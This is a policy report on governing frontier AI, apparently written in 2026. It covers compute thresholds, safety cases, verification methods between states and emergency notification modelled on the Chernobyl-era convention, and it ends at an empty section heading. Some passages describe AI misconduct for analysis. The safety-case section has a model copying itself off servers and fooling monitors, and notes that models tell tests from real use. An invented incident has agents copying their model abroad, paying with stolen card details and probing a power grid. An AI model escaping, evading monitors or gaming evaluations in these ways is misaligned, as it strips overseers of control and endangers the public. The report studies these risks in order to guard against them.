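The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. The Commission uses it because it combines model size and the amount of training data into one number that companies can estimate easily and before training starts. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions in SB 53, the law requires it to look for definitions that are easy to apply, can be applied before training, and can be checked by outsiders.

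One problem is that training a model to a given ability takes less and less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over three years, and the EU's presumption would no longer cover it. The EU's *Recital 111* calls for the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve. But lowering it would also bring in many harmless models, and raising it to exclude them would miss more of the small, efficient ones.

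Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold, even if the model gains much of the stronger one's ability. SB 53 counts the computation for a model's original training and later modifications, but it does not mention the computation used to generate training data with another model.

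The third weakness is that a training-compute threshold doesn't count computing power used after training. Bengio and colleagues report that models do much better on hard problems in mathematics, software and science when they use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering. A developer could therefore make a model below the threshold more capable by letting it use more computing power for each answer. Bengio and colleagues also find that larger initial training runs still improve models, so a very large run remains a good reason for a government to ask questions.

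A capability threshold would avoid some of these problems, but someone would have to choose the tests and the score that triggers the duty. They would also have to set which tools the model may use, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. Without such rules, a developer could stay below the threshold by testing its model with little effort. The tests would have to be repeated during training and after major updates. Even then, a low score might not show that a model lacks the capability, since, as Bengio and colleagues note, models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

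The EU's act already has a capability criterion alongside its compute threshold. It requires evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" but sets no qualifying score. The quickest workable design is probably to use compute to determine which developers must test and report, and the test results to determine what they must do next. The government would need to keep the power to designate smaller models, because distilled models would otherwise escape the requirements.

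### What a safety case would have to show

According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a developer typically prepares a safety case before a major decision, such as whether to deploy a system. An independent third party reviews it before it goes to the decision-makers, such as a board or a regulator. The method is common in nuclear power and aviation. Unlike a company's safety framework, a safety case covers a single system.

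Suppose a company wants to use a new model in its own research and has to show that the model will not copy itself off the company's servers. It might argue that the model lacks the skill, that access controls would stop it anyway, and that monitors would catch any attempt in time. The evidence could include skill tests, attempted break-ins by outside specialists, and trials in which staff imitate an escape to test whether the monitors detect it.

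If the chances of these three protections failing in a given year were 10%, 5% and 2%, and the failures were independent, the chance of an escape would be 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one in 10,000. But a model able to defeat the access controls would probably also be better at fooling the monitors. If the monitors failed half the time in such cases, the chance would rise to one in 400. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the failures are independent, which nobody knows how to check.

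Testing cannot supply the missing confidence. To be 95% sure that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, all realistic enough for the model to behave as it would in normal use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that where very high confidence is necessary, testing alone is not enough, and engineers must also thoroughly understand a system's internal design and operation. Engineers have that understanding of a reactor's cooling system but not of a large AI model.

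The Venice signatories asked for a "high-confidence safety case" because testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, but no method can yet provide one. They had also written that the science needed to control advanced AI did not exist. Read strictly, their proposal would stop the deployment of every model above the early-warning thresholds until that science exists. Some of the signatories might welcome that, but a government should understand this effect before enacting the proposal.

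The published versions of the statement also set different standards. IDAIS defines the safety case as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community". Under the version in Noema, the developer must show "a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner". A regulator could apply the second standard by accepting a reasoned judgement of what is low. The first is much harder to apply, because scientists who disagree about the danger as much as Hinton and LeCun do would rarely find the same analysis convincing.

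Developers in 2026 already produce weaker versions of safety cases. Anthropic argues in its risk reports, such as the one METR reviewed, that its models pose little catastrophic risk. Most of the relevant developers have also signed the EU's code of practice, whose safety chapter calls for a report on each model explaining why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable.

Safety cases depend on choices that companies make for themselves. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists some of them, including what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Developers do not have to disclose that they made these choices. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. A regulator could adopt this idea quickly by requiring every safety case to begin with a list of such choices.

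A safety case without numbers could become a company's advocacy for its own product. Independent review is the main protection against this serious risk. Governments could also copy SB 53's ban on developers making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Even an imperfect safety case would give investigators a record of what the company believed before an accident.

### The readiness test

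| Question | Registration | Safety case with audit | What existing law and practice offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Partial: models and training runs; unclear on modified versions | Partial: deployment of models past early-warning thresholds; earlier approval optional | The EU's rules on modified models |
| At what threshold? | None: "certain" thresholds | None | 10^25 or 10^26 operations; no agreed capability score |
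| Measured how, and with what error? | None | None: "quantitative", with no method | The compute formula; developers' own tests |
| Run by whom? | Partial: national governments | Partial: national authorities and independent auditors | The EU's AI Office; reviews by invitation, such as METR's |
| What follows a suspicious case? | None: unnamed "levers" | Partial: experts could withhold approval; automatic shutdown outside the approved use | The EU's powers to test, restrict and withdraw models |
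| Accepted by whom, with what authority? | None: scientists in their own names | None: the same | Binding law in the EU and California; a voluntary code for model reports |

Adding the European provisions would give a government a usable answer to every question about registration, although the measure of danger would be crude. The government could enact registration first and set the standard for safety cases later.

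Finding people to do the work would take longer than writing the law. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 and finds that independent evaluators qualified to assess the leading models are even scarcer. The Venice signatories wanted such evaluators to examine every model above the thresholds before its release. METR took 11 weeks to study one question at one company, and at that pace a team could complete fewer than five such studies a year.

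## How could one country check that another was complying?

A government today could find most of another country's largest AI data centres, but it could not reliably tell what the computers inside had been doing. To find out, it would need cooperation from the other country and equipment that engineers have only begun to build.

The IDAIS signatories in Venice wrote in 2024 that comprehensive verification could "eventually" happen through independent audits, software such as audit trails, and mechanisms built into AI chips, but they described each method in only a few words. They wanted governments and philanthropists to pay for research into these methods through special funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. They expected the methods to help states check developers first, and later to help them check other states' claims,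 such as declarations of large training runs.

Funding has not reached that scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of hardware designs, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a somewhat wider field. According to Casper and Mindermann, AI investment in 2026 is on course to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy. Researchers outside the dialogues have produced most of the detailed designs.

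Baker and colleagues start from a declaration, in which a country lists its large AI data centres and what it uses them for. The other side then has to establish four things:

- The computers did the work the country declared.
- That work followed the agreed rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The country has no large data centres it failed to declare.

A cheating country needs only one gap, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. The three Venice routes deal mainly with the first three points. The fourth is closer to the problem seismologists faced in 1958.

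### Independent audits

In an audit, inspectors choose a site, read its records, question its staff and compare what they learn with the declaration. Baker and colleagues would add whistleblower programmes. Employees could confidentially see part of their employer's declaration, to check it for false statements, and would regularly meet inspectors in person. National intelligence services would look for violations separately.

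These methods rely on the difficulty of keeping many people quiet. The developers' papers credit 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. But a state could give secret work to a small, closely watched group, and Baker and colleagues expected automation to reduce the number of people needed. That has already started to happen at Anthropic. Audits are the easiest method to use at short notice, but they are probably becoming less effective. Some potential witnesses would remain, such as the technicians who build and maintain data centres.

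Audits also give inspectors knowledge they cannot unlearn, such as how a company trains its models, and their government may be the company's main rival. The two sides could limit interviews to agreed questions and escort inspectors everywhere, as they do in nuclear arms control, but narrower questions also make it easier to hide something.

Auditors can do some of the checking remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live video tours in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. The paper rates remote video inspection as relatively established and suggests using export controls to try out methods for a wider agreement. A video tour can show that a chip is where its owner says it is, but it reveals almost nothing about what the chip is computing.

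### Audit trails

An audit trail is a record of a data centre's work that the operator cannot later change without the inspectors noticing. The usual tool is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same hash or work out the data from the hash.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the most specific design:

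1. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world calculate hashes of the data passing in either direction.
2. The inspecting country receives only the hashes and records when they arrived. The operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes, and the operator has to deliver the matching data to a secure facility. If the operator has altered the data, the hashes will not match.
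4. Computers at the facility repeat the declared work, check that it gives the recorded output, and report whether it followed the rules.

The inspectors need to check only a random sample of the records. If an operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999^3200), even if there were billions of records. The design also avoids the common problem of finding a chip that both countries trust. Simple optical splitters copy the light in the cable, so the operator can see exactly what the device sends to the inspectors.

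The inspectors see no secrets at the data centre, but the secure facility would receive customers' conversations and possibly the model itself. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a neutral data centre that both countries would build, guard and monitor together, and where neither could see the other's data. The inspectors also need to keep their tests secret, because a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who saw the questions could train the model to pass. Nobody has yet built such a neutral data centre.

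Devices at the edge of a data centre would miss work that stays inside it. A company could train a forbidden model there without producing a hash. The design by Cankaya and colleagues aims only to make it infeasible to send the results out unnoticed through the monitored cables, but a model that does AI research might be valuable without ever leaving the data centre. Recording the traffic between chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues find that the strongest version of this would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips.

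Repeating the work is also harder than it sounds, because the same AI computation can give slightly different results each time. The two countries would need to agree beforehand how large a difference to accept as innocent. The Geneva negotiators had much the same argument about seismographs after the plan had already been proposed.

Sensors could separately check whether a data centre did more work than it declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a laboratory test on a single chip in which the electric current revealed undeclared training. However, the method depends on an honest recording of permitted work for comparison.

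### Mechanisms built into chips

The third route gets evidence from the AI chips themselves. Some leading chips already have the two main features this requires. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software. Confidential computing lets two parties inspect a program and then run it on their data without showing that data to each other.

The chip would log which code and data it used and sign the log with a digital key locked inside the chip. Inspectors would compare the signed logs with the declaration. This could give them the most precise evidence of the three routes, since they would not have to infer the chip's work from cables or power meters. In principle, the logs need not reveal the model or its training data.

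Each country would have to trust chips that a rival may have designed. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a buyer cannot rule out a hidden function for spying or sabotage. Some proposals would also have chips refuse to run work that breaks the rules or lacks a licence. That would help with undeclared data centres too, but whoever controlled the licences could switch off another country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

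These features also have security flaws. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Many hardware flaws can't be repaired after production, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Older chips that lack the features would produce no certificates.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes one small, successful demonstration by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, in which the parties inspected code together and then ran it on private data from several organisations. Harack thinks regulators and companies could use this approach at scale now for ordinary commercial models, but he would not rely on it to withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it. A domestic regulator could therefore benefit from chip-based checks well before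 a rival government could, which fits the order the Venice signatories expected.

### How long would preparation take?

| Work | What it would use | Estimated preparation | What existed at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Chip features or network devices, with a neutral data centre | Network and other external devices: perhaps several months. New chip features: several years. Whole system: a few years | Confidential computing on some leading chips |
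| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Six separate layers: chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | People-based layers: little. Technical layers: no date, but substantial research first | Established practice for the people-based layers; limited versions of the chip features |
| Harack, 2026 | Confidential computing first, a neutral data centre later | Commercial models: possible now. A more robust system: a few years | The demonstration with Anthropic |
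| Cankaya and colleagues, 2026 | Hashes of all traffic in and out | A small team for a few months, for a demonstration device | A design |

Harack and colleagues also compare what states could verify in 2025 with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. Rules on the work of data centres go from "no" to "yes", while a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies goes only from "no" to "maybe". They rate an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks as already verifiable in 2025, within political limits. Their optimism deserves some weight because they assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and AI training spread efficiently over many small sites.

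But these are estimates of engineering time, and they assume that governments want the result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a long catalogue of possible methods, assumes committed support from key decision-makers from the start. Without that support, methods said to be "a few years" away could stay unfinished indefinitely.

At the end of 2026, verification work is still at the scale of single racks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that records network traffic and reruns declared work on one rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo makes this kind of equipment, so it has a reason to be hopeful. Another company, Lucid Computing, operates a test bed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the failures as well as the successes, as the field needs.

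The field is also very small. About 40 people attended an early workshop on verifying AI treaties, according to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. The dialogues are starting to contribute to it. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western authors. The paper draws on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify together and where the limits lie. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its official AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

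### Would anyone notice a large training run?

None of the three routes helps much if inspectors don't know a data centre exists. Suppose a country secretly trains a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That speed is roughly 40% of the maximum for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

- Work needed: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
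- Time available: 100 days = 8.64 × 10^6 seconds
- Chips needed: (2.5 × 10^11) ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 1,000 such chips use about one megawatt. The run would draw about 29 megawatts day and night, as much as roughly 24,000 American homes, and use about 70 gigawatt-hours in total. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same run would use less energy on them.

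**Satellites** would probably reveal a large data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten find that images reliably show those above about 10 megawatts, because their cooling equipment looks out of place on a fairly small building. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below, though four is a tiny sample and intelligence agencies may do better. Deliberate concealment would make detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

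A picture of the building would not show what was happening inside. A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably too low. The run might also occupy part of a much larger data centre that is already known.

**Power records** would show a large load that barely changes between day and night. But inspectors would need the local electricity company to hand over the records, and other businesses use power in a similar way. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, for example, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that inspectors could not use power records alone to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling.

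Tracing **chip sales** would narrow the search. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Those chips would still be enough for about 34 runs of this size at once. A well-known company could also use chips it bought openly.

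A run a hundred times smaller needs 290 chips and 0.29 megawatts of power. The table also includes the European threshold of 10^25 operations, which lies between the two. The costs assume $30,000 a chip.

| | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, for a 100-day run | 29,000 | 2,900 | 290 |
| Power | 29 MW | 2.9 MW | 0.29 MW |
| Cost of chips | $870 million | $87 million | $9 million |
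| Satellites | Probably show the building | Unreliable | Very unlikely to help |
| Power records | A large load, but an ambiguous one | Hard to tell from other businesses | Lost among ordinary commercial customers |
| Chip sales | A large purchase, if records are complete | Easier to miss | Very easy to miss |

The smallest run would need about three shipping containers of equipment, with cooling units like those on many commercial buildings, or the 29,000-chip data centre could finish it in a day. No remote method would be likely to detect the run.

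This is a problem for anyone who wants a low threshold. A 100-day training run at the European threshold of 10^25 operations is already too small for satellites to detect reliably. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, would ban training above 10^24 operations and monitor groups of as few as 16 H100 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Satellites could not find groups that small, so the draft relies on tracking the chips.

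Tracking new chips looks more promising than searching for buildings. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Chips already sold would be harder to track, because someone would first have to find them when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, which is a rival government's main concern.

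### How this differs from detecting a nuclear test

A station thousands of kilometres away can record an underground nuclear test without the testing country's permission. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements like these, which trained experts can check independently, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance.

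A data centre gives off much the same heat whether it is training a forbidden model or doing permitted work, so satellite images of its cooling equipment would not show which. The Geneva experts worried about unexplained earthquakes. By the same standard, every large data centre in the world would count as unexplained, and inspectors would have to visit all of them.

Limits on AI may also become harder to check over time. A test ban became steadily easier to check as seismographs improved, because a five-kiloton bomb always releases the same amount of energy. But the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to make dangerous training runs too small for anyone to detect. Baker and colleagues accept that verification could not hold back a given capability forever. They see it as a way to oversee the newest systems while societies prepare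 defences.

Building and running a very large data centre is probably the closest equivalent to a nuclear test, because outsiders can see signs of it. Chip-making is similarly visible because it needs a few enormous factories. A cyberattack leaves traces on the victim's computers, but those at Hugging Face did not identify the attacker. Anyone can test an open model once it is released, but by then it is too late to stop the release.

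Other activities, such as fine-tuning a model, using it in a company's own research or copying it to another machine, give almost no sign that a distant observer would notice. The first Beijing red line is about systems that copy or improve themselves, so it covers some of the activities that are hardest to detect from abroad.

### The readiness test

| Question | The Venice text on verification | Answer | What later designs offer |
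|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Developers' test results and safeguards; later, states' claims, including declared training runs | Partial | The four checks from Baker and colleagues |
| At what threshold? | "Significant" training runs | None | Thousands of chips for several months, from Baker and colleagues; 10^24 operations in the draft treaty |
| Measured how, and with what error? | Three routes, with no method for any of them | None | Random checks of hashes with a known chance of success; satellites above about 10 MW |
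| Run by whom? | Independent auditors and domestic authorities; an international body could set standards | Partial | A neutral data centre under joint control |
| What follows a suspicious case? | Possible penalties, such as loss of market access; no procedure for investigating | Partial | A series of steps from Baker and colleagues |
| Accepted by whom, with what authority? | Scientists in their own names | None | A voluntary demonstration by Anthropic and a British government institute |

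Baker and colleagues give more detail on handling suspicious cases than the Geneva experts, who agreed only that inspectors "can" visit. The inspecting side could first ask for an explanation, then investigate a particular site, demand more intrusive checks, call for a temporary pause of the computers and finally impose a partial penalty. A government could easily copy that list into an agreement, but it would still have to negotiate who decides when to move from one step to the next, which the Geneva negotiators never settled.

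Exchanging lists of their data centres above 10 megawatts might be the quickest useful first step for two governments after a crisis. Each could compare the other's list with its own satellite images, without waiting for new equipment. Such a list would also be less sensitive than most AI secrets, because it shows where the chips are but not how anyone trains a model. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

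## What would governments do in an emergency under these proposals?

In an AI emergency, a government that had followed the dialogues' advice would have a national authority in charge, a body linking that authority to its counterparts abroad, and a joint plan. But the scientists left the plan for the authorities to write, so nobody has settled who calls whom, how soon, or who may switch off which systems. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, governments took guidelines more detailed than these proposals and turned them into a treaty within five months, though they left out some of the most useful parts.

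### What the scientists proposed

Under the main emergency proposal, in the 2024 IDAIS Venice statement, each state would first develop authorities that could detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders. These authorities would then draw up a global contingency plan for severe incidents. In the longer term, states would create a system to prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe.

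The authorities would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires and making contingency plans. An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures. The signatories wanted these measures for advanced AI systems "regardless of their development timescale", so governments would not first have to agree on how soon such systems would arrive.

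The proposals do not define a severe incident. Casper and Mindermann report that AI safety incidents now affect millions of users, so an authority that passed on every one would overwhelm its foreign counterparts with messages. The definition would have to exclude nearly all of these incidents.

The Venice text mentions tripwires twice without specifying what would trigger them or what response would follow. The closest it comes is in the passage on safety cases, which suggests automatic checks that shut a model down if somebody runs it in an environment its safety case does not cover. These checks would probably stop a careless customer, but they would be less useful against a model that had copied its own weights to another machine, because the copy could run on software without them.

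A complete tripwire might require a developer to tell its government within two hours if anyone finds a model's weights outside the developer's control, and to stop all its other agents running on that model until investigators know how the copy got out. Governments might well reject the two-hour limit, but they would have a specific proposal to negotiate over.

The later statements add little about emergency measures. None of the three requests in IDAIS's summary of the Shanghai statement is an emergency measure, although monitoring models after release would help developers notice problems. The London proposal to share signs of attacks was mainly about human attackers.

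Clymer and colleagues, who include staff of the Safe AI Forum, wanted quick warnings from developers, but these would go only to the developers' home governments. The Brookings–Tsinghua group has no well-known public protocol for emergencies. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials proposed their own notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

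### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose that AI agents at an American laboratory, without being told to, copy their model onto rented servers in Guizhou, a Chinese province with many data centres. The countries could equally be reversed.

**At hour 0,** a technician at the Chinese hosting company notices that a new customer has rented 400 machines and paid with stolen card details. So far, this looks like ordinary fraud. Under the Venice proposal, the Chinese authority is responsible for detecting AI incidents, but hosting companies are not required to look for them.

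**Hour 3.** Engineers find a large model file on the machines and agents trying to rent more machines. The company calls the Chinese authorities. The Venice signatories wanted incident reporting but set no time limit. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The law would not apply to a hosting company, even in California.

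**Hour 6.** Chinese officials want to know whose model it is. No dialogue text lists foreign contacts or specifies what evidence to send. If the officials knew whom to call, they could send a hash of the model file. The American laboratory could compare it with the hashes of its own models, and a match would identify the model without either side handing over the file. If registration had included a hash of each model, the officials might not need the laboratory's help. But the hash would not match if the agents had altered their copy even slightly.

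A timetable measured in hours is optimistic, because the laboratory might not know that anything was missing. OpenAI needed 11 days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, even though both companies are American.

At hour 10, somebody has to decide whether to switch the machines off. The hosting company can switch off those on its own premises. The Oxford demand for immediate shutdown covered all of a system's copies, but the dialogue texts do not specify who gives the order when copies are abroad. American officials might want every copy stopped simultaneously, in case stopping some makes the others react. Chinese investigators might want to keep a few machines running, because cutting the power destroys some evidence.

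China now has a working copy of a leading American model, and the laboratory also wants it returned, or at least deleted. No dialogue text covers what the host country must do with the copy, and this could easily become the main dispute of the day.

**At hour 16**, the investigators discover that the agents also probed the network of a state-owned power company. Officials in Beijing begin to suspect American intelligence. The best evidence is in the laboratory's records, which include the agents' instructions and any commands people gave them. Nothing in the dialogue texts would oblige the laboratory to share these records with China. The texts also give no method for determining whether people ordered an attack or agents began it on their own.

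The records might not settle the matter anyway. The laboratory could have edited them, and an intelligence service might use AI agents because the result would look like an accident.

The timing of the warning might be more convincing. If the laboratory had called before the hosting company noticed anything, an attack would seem much less likely, because attackers rarely warn their victims. Both governments therefore have a reason to want a very short deadline for the first report, even if it contains almost no detail.

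At hour 24, journalists have the story, and other countries are asking whether their servers also hold copies. The global contingency plan would apply here, but no one has written it. The dialogue texts do not cover when to warn other countries or who should speak to the public.

### From guidelines to treaty after Chernobyl

Nuclear officials had worked on many of these questions before Chernobyl. In 1982, 44 of 56 countries told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that they might need outside help in a major radiation accident, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Two years later the agency convened experts and observers from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union. Their eight pages of recommendations, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), gave non-binding advice to neighbouring countries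 that wanted to make their own arrangements.

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union had taken part in the meeting that wrote the guidelines, but it made no public announcement until 28 April, after instruments in Sweden detected the radiation.

Governments then moved quickly. On 21 May the IAEA's board called for draft agreements, and experts from 62 countries wrote them between 21 July and 15 August. The agency's General Conference adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) on 26 September, five months after the explosion. Flakus and Johnson, two IAEA officials, note that a second convention, on emergency assistance, took no longer. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October and now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification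 Convention)*.

The treaty entered into force six months after the explosion, which is very fast for a treaty but might still be slow for AI. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic reports, it would nearly triple in that time.

A comparison of the two texts shows what governments took from the guidelines.

| Guidelines of 1985 | Convention of 1986 |
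|---|---|
| Report a possible or actual release that might cross a border and could matter for safety | Kept, in similar words |
| Notify the other country "forthwith" | Kept |
| Have contact points available 24 hours a day | Kept |
| Share seven kinds of data, such as the nature of the accident, the weather and protective measures | Kept, with the cause and the predicted behaviour of the release added |
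| Link warnings to the emergency categories in each plant's own plan | Left out |
| Set up a way to verify warnings, and test the communication lines frequently | Left out |
| Agree in advance on how to deal with language differences | Left out |
| Keep shared information confidential | Changed: recipients may use it freely unless the sender provides it in confidence |
| Prepare joint emergency plans and test them in exercises | Left out, though states "may consider" further arrangements |
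| Inform the public in both countries at the same time, as far as possible | Left out |
| Make arrangements between neighbouring states | Widened to any state that the accident may physically affect, with the IAEA passing on warnings |

The treaty adopted most of what a duty officer needs in the first hour of an emergency, but very little of the preparation that would help that hour go well. Some of the drafters saw this at the time, as the record of their final session in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) shows. The Argentine expert objected that the draft did not reflect all the recommendations of 1985, and wanted technical committees to put the chapters on reportable events and joint planning into practice. The Austrian expert credited governments with the political will to turn the guidelines into draft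 conventions, but found the compromise "somewhat disappointing".

Iran's expert had tried to keep part of the planning chapter. He argued that notification would work only if countries had planned beforehand, and he proposed mentioning "advance emergency response planning" in the article on further agreements. Some experts disliked the word "emergency", so he offered to delete it. The American expert still opposed the proposal, and Iran withdrew it. The United States considered the convention fully adequate without further arrangements.

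It is hard to know how much time the guidelines saved. The drafters clearly used them, since all seven kinds of data reappear in the treaty and the IAEA later reprinted the guidelines beside the working drafts. But a prepared text had achieved little by itself. The American expert recalled that his government had made a proposal in 1981 and that the world had not been ready for such conventions until "the last few months". Chernobyl made the matter urgent, and the guidelines probably helped officials act before that urgency faded.

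### What the treaty left to each state

The treaty sets no numerical threshold for reporting a release. A state must report a release that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state, and in practice the country with the damaged reactor has to judge that first. Italy's expert refused to join the consensus on this point. He wanted states to report every significant release, whether or not it crossed a border, because an accident that seems local may later affect other countries.

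The Swiss expert thought that a warning would come too late if it waited for radiation to cross the border. He preferred a simpler rule, that a state notify others whenever an accident led it to protect its own population. He also pointed out that European governments had interpreted the same radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl.

An AI agreement could borrow the Swiss idea. A government would warn the other side whenever it, or a developer on its territory, took an emergency step such as shutting down a model or cutting a laboratory off from the internet. Officials could check whether such a step had occurred without measuring how dangerous the model was. But a company might delay the step to avoid having to report it.

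States also kept control over whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The treaty covers military reactors, but for weapons accidents it provides only that states "may notify". Until the day before the final session, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons. The word "may" made agreement possible, much as "can" had in 1958. This time the drafters openly accepted that the word left the choice to each state, and the American, Soviet, British and Chinese experts all indicated that their governments would report such accidents voluntarily.

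France went further and claimed that the treaty implicitly let a state withhold information if its national security was at risk. A government could make the same claim about almost any serious incident at a leading AI laboratory, since the facts that explain the incident might also help a rival build or attack a model. States can also opt out of the treaty's binding dispute procedures. The treaty has no inspections or penalties, which presumably made it easier to accept.

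The duty to report also falls only on the state responsible for the damaged facility, because that state normally knows most about the accident. The Argentine expert regretted that the drafters had dropped an article under which affected countries would have sent their own radiation measurements to the IAEA.

In the hypothetical AI incident, the Chinese host discovers the agents first, and the American laboratory may not know that anything has happened. A treaty copied from the nuclear treaty would require the laboratory's government to report an accident it had not noticed, but would let the host stay silent and study the model. An AI agreement would therefore need to bind both the laboratory's government and the host.

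Governments are also more tempted to hide an AI incident than a nuclear accident. The Soviet government could not hide the Chernobyl accident for long once Sweden had measured the radiation, but Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. A government that expects to stay anonymous has less reason to admit that a laboratory in its country caused an incident.

### The readiness test

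| Question | The Venice emergency proposal | Answer | What the nuclear texts could lend |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | "Severe AI incidents and catastrophic risks", without a definition | Partial | A list of the facilities and activities that the duty covers |
| At what threshold? | Tripwires, with no conditions | None | A trigger in words: an accident that could matter for another state's safety |
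| Measured how, and with what error? | Authorities "detect" incidents, by no stated method | None | A list of data to share, but no margin of error |
| Run by whom? | Domestic authorities, with an international body to bring them together | Partial | Named authorities and contact points, available continuously |
| What follows a suspicious case? | Incident reports and a contingency plan, both unwritten | Partial | Immediate notice, regular updates and prompt answers to questions |
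| Accepted by whom, with what authority? | Scientists in their own names | None | A binding treaty with 136 parties |

Zhang Ya-Qin, a co-founder of IDAIS, is more optimistic on the last question. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, a press release from the research organisation FAR.AI, he says many governments, including China's, have used the IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies. He doesn't name any of those policies, and using the statements as a reference is much weaker than committing to them.

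An official could adapt the nuclear treaty's list of data for AI in an afternoon. The first message might include the developer and model, the time and place of discovery, a hash of any model file, the suspected cause, the location of other copies and the steps taken to stop them. The sender would fill in what it knew and send the rest later, as the treaty allows.

The nuclear texts have no clauses on shutting down copies abroad or deleting a foreign model from the host's servers, because a damaged reactor stays where it is. The two governments would have to draft those clauses themselves, which would probably be easier before one of them had the other's model.

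## What did governments adopt after the AI incidents of 2026?

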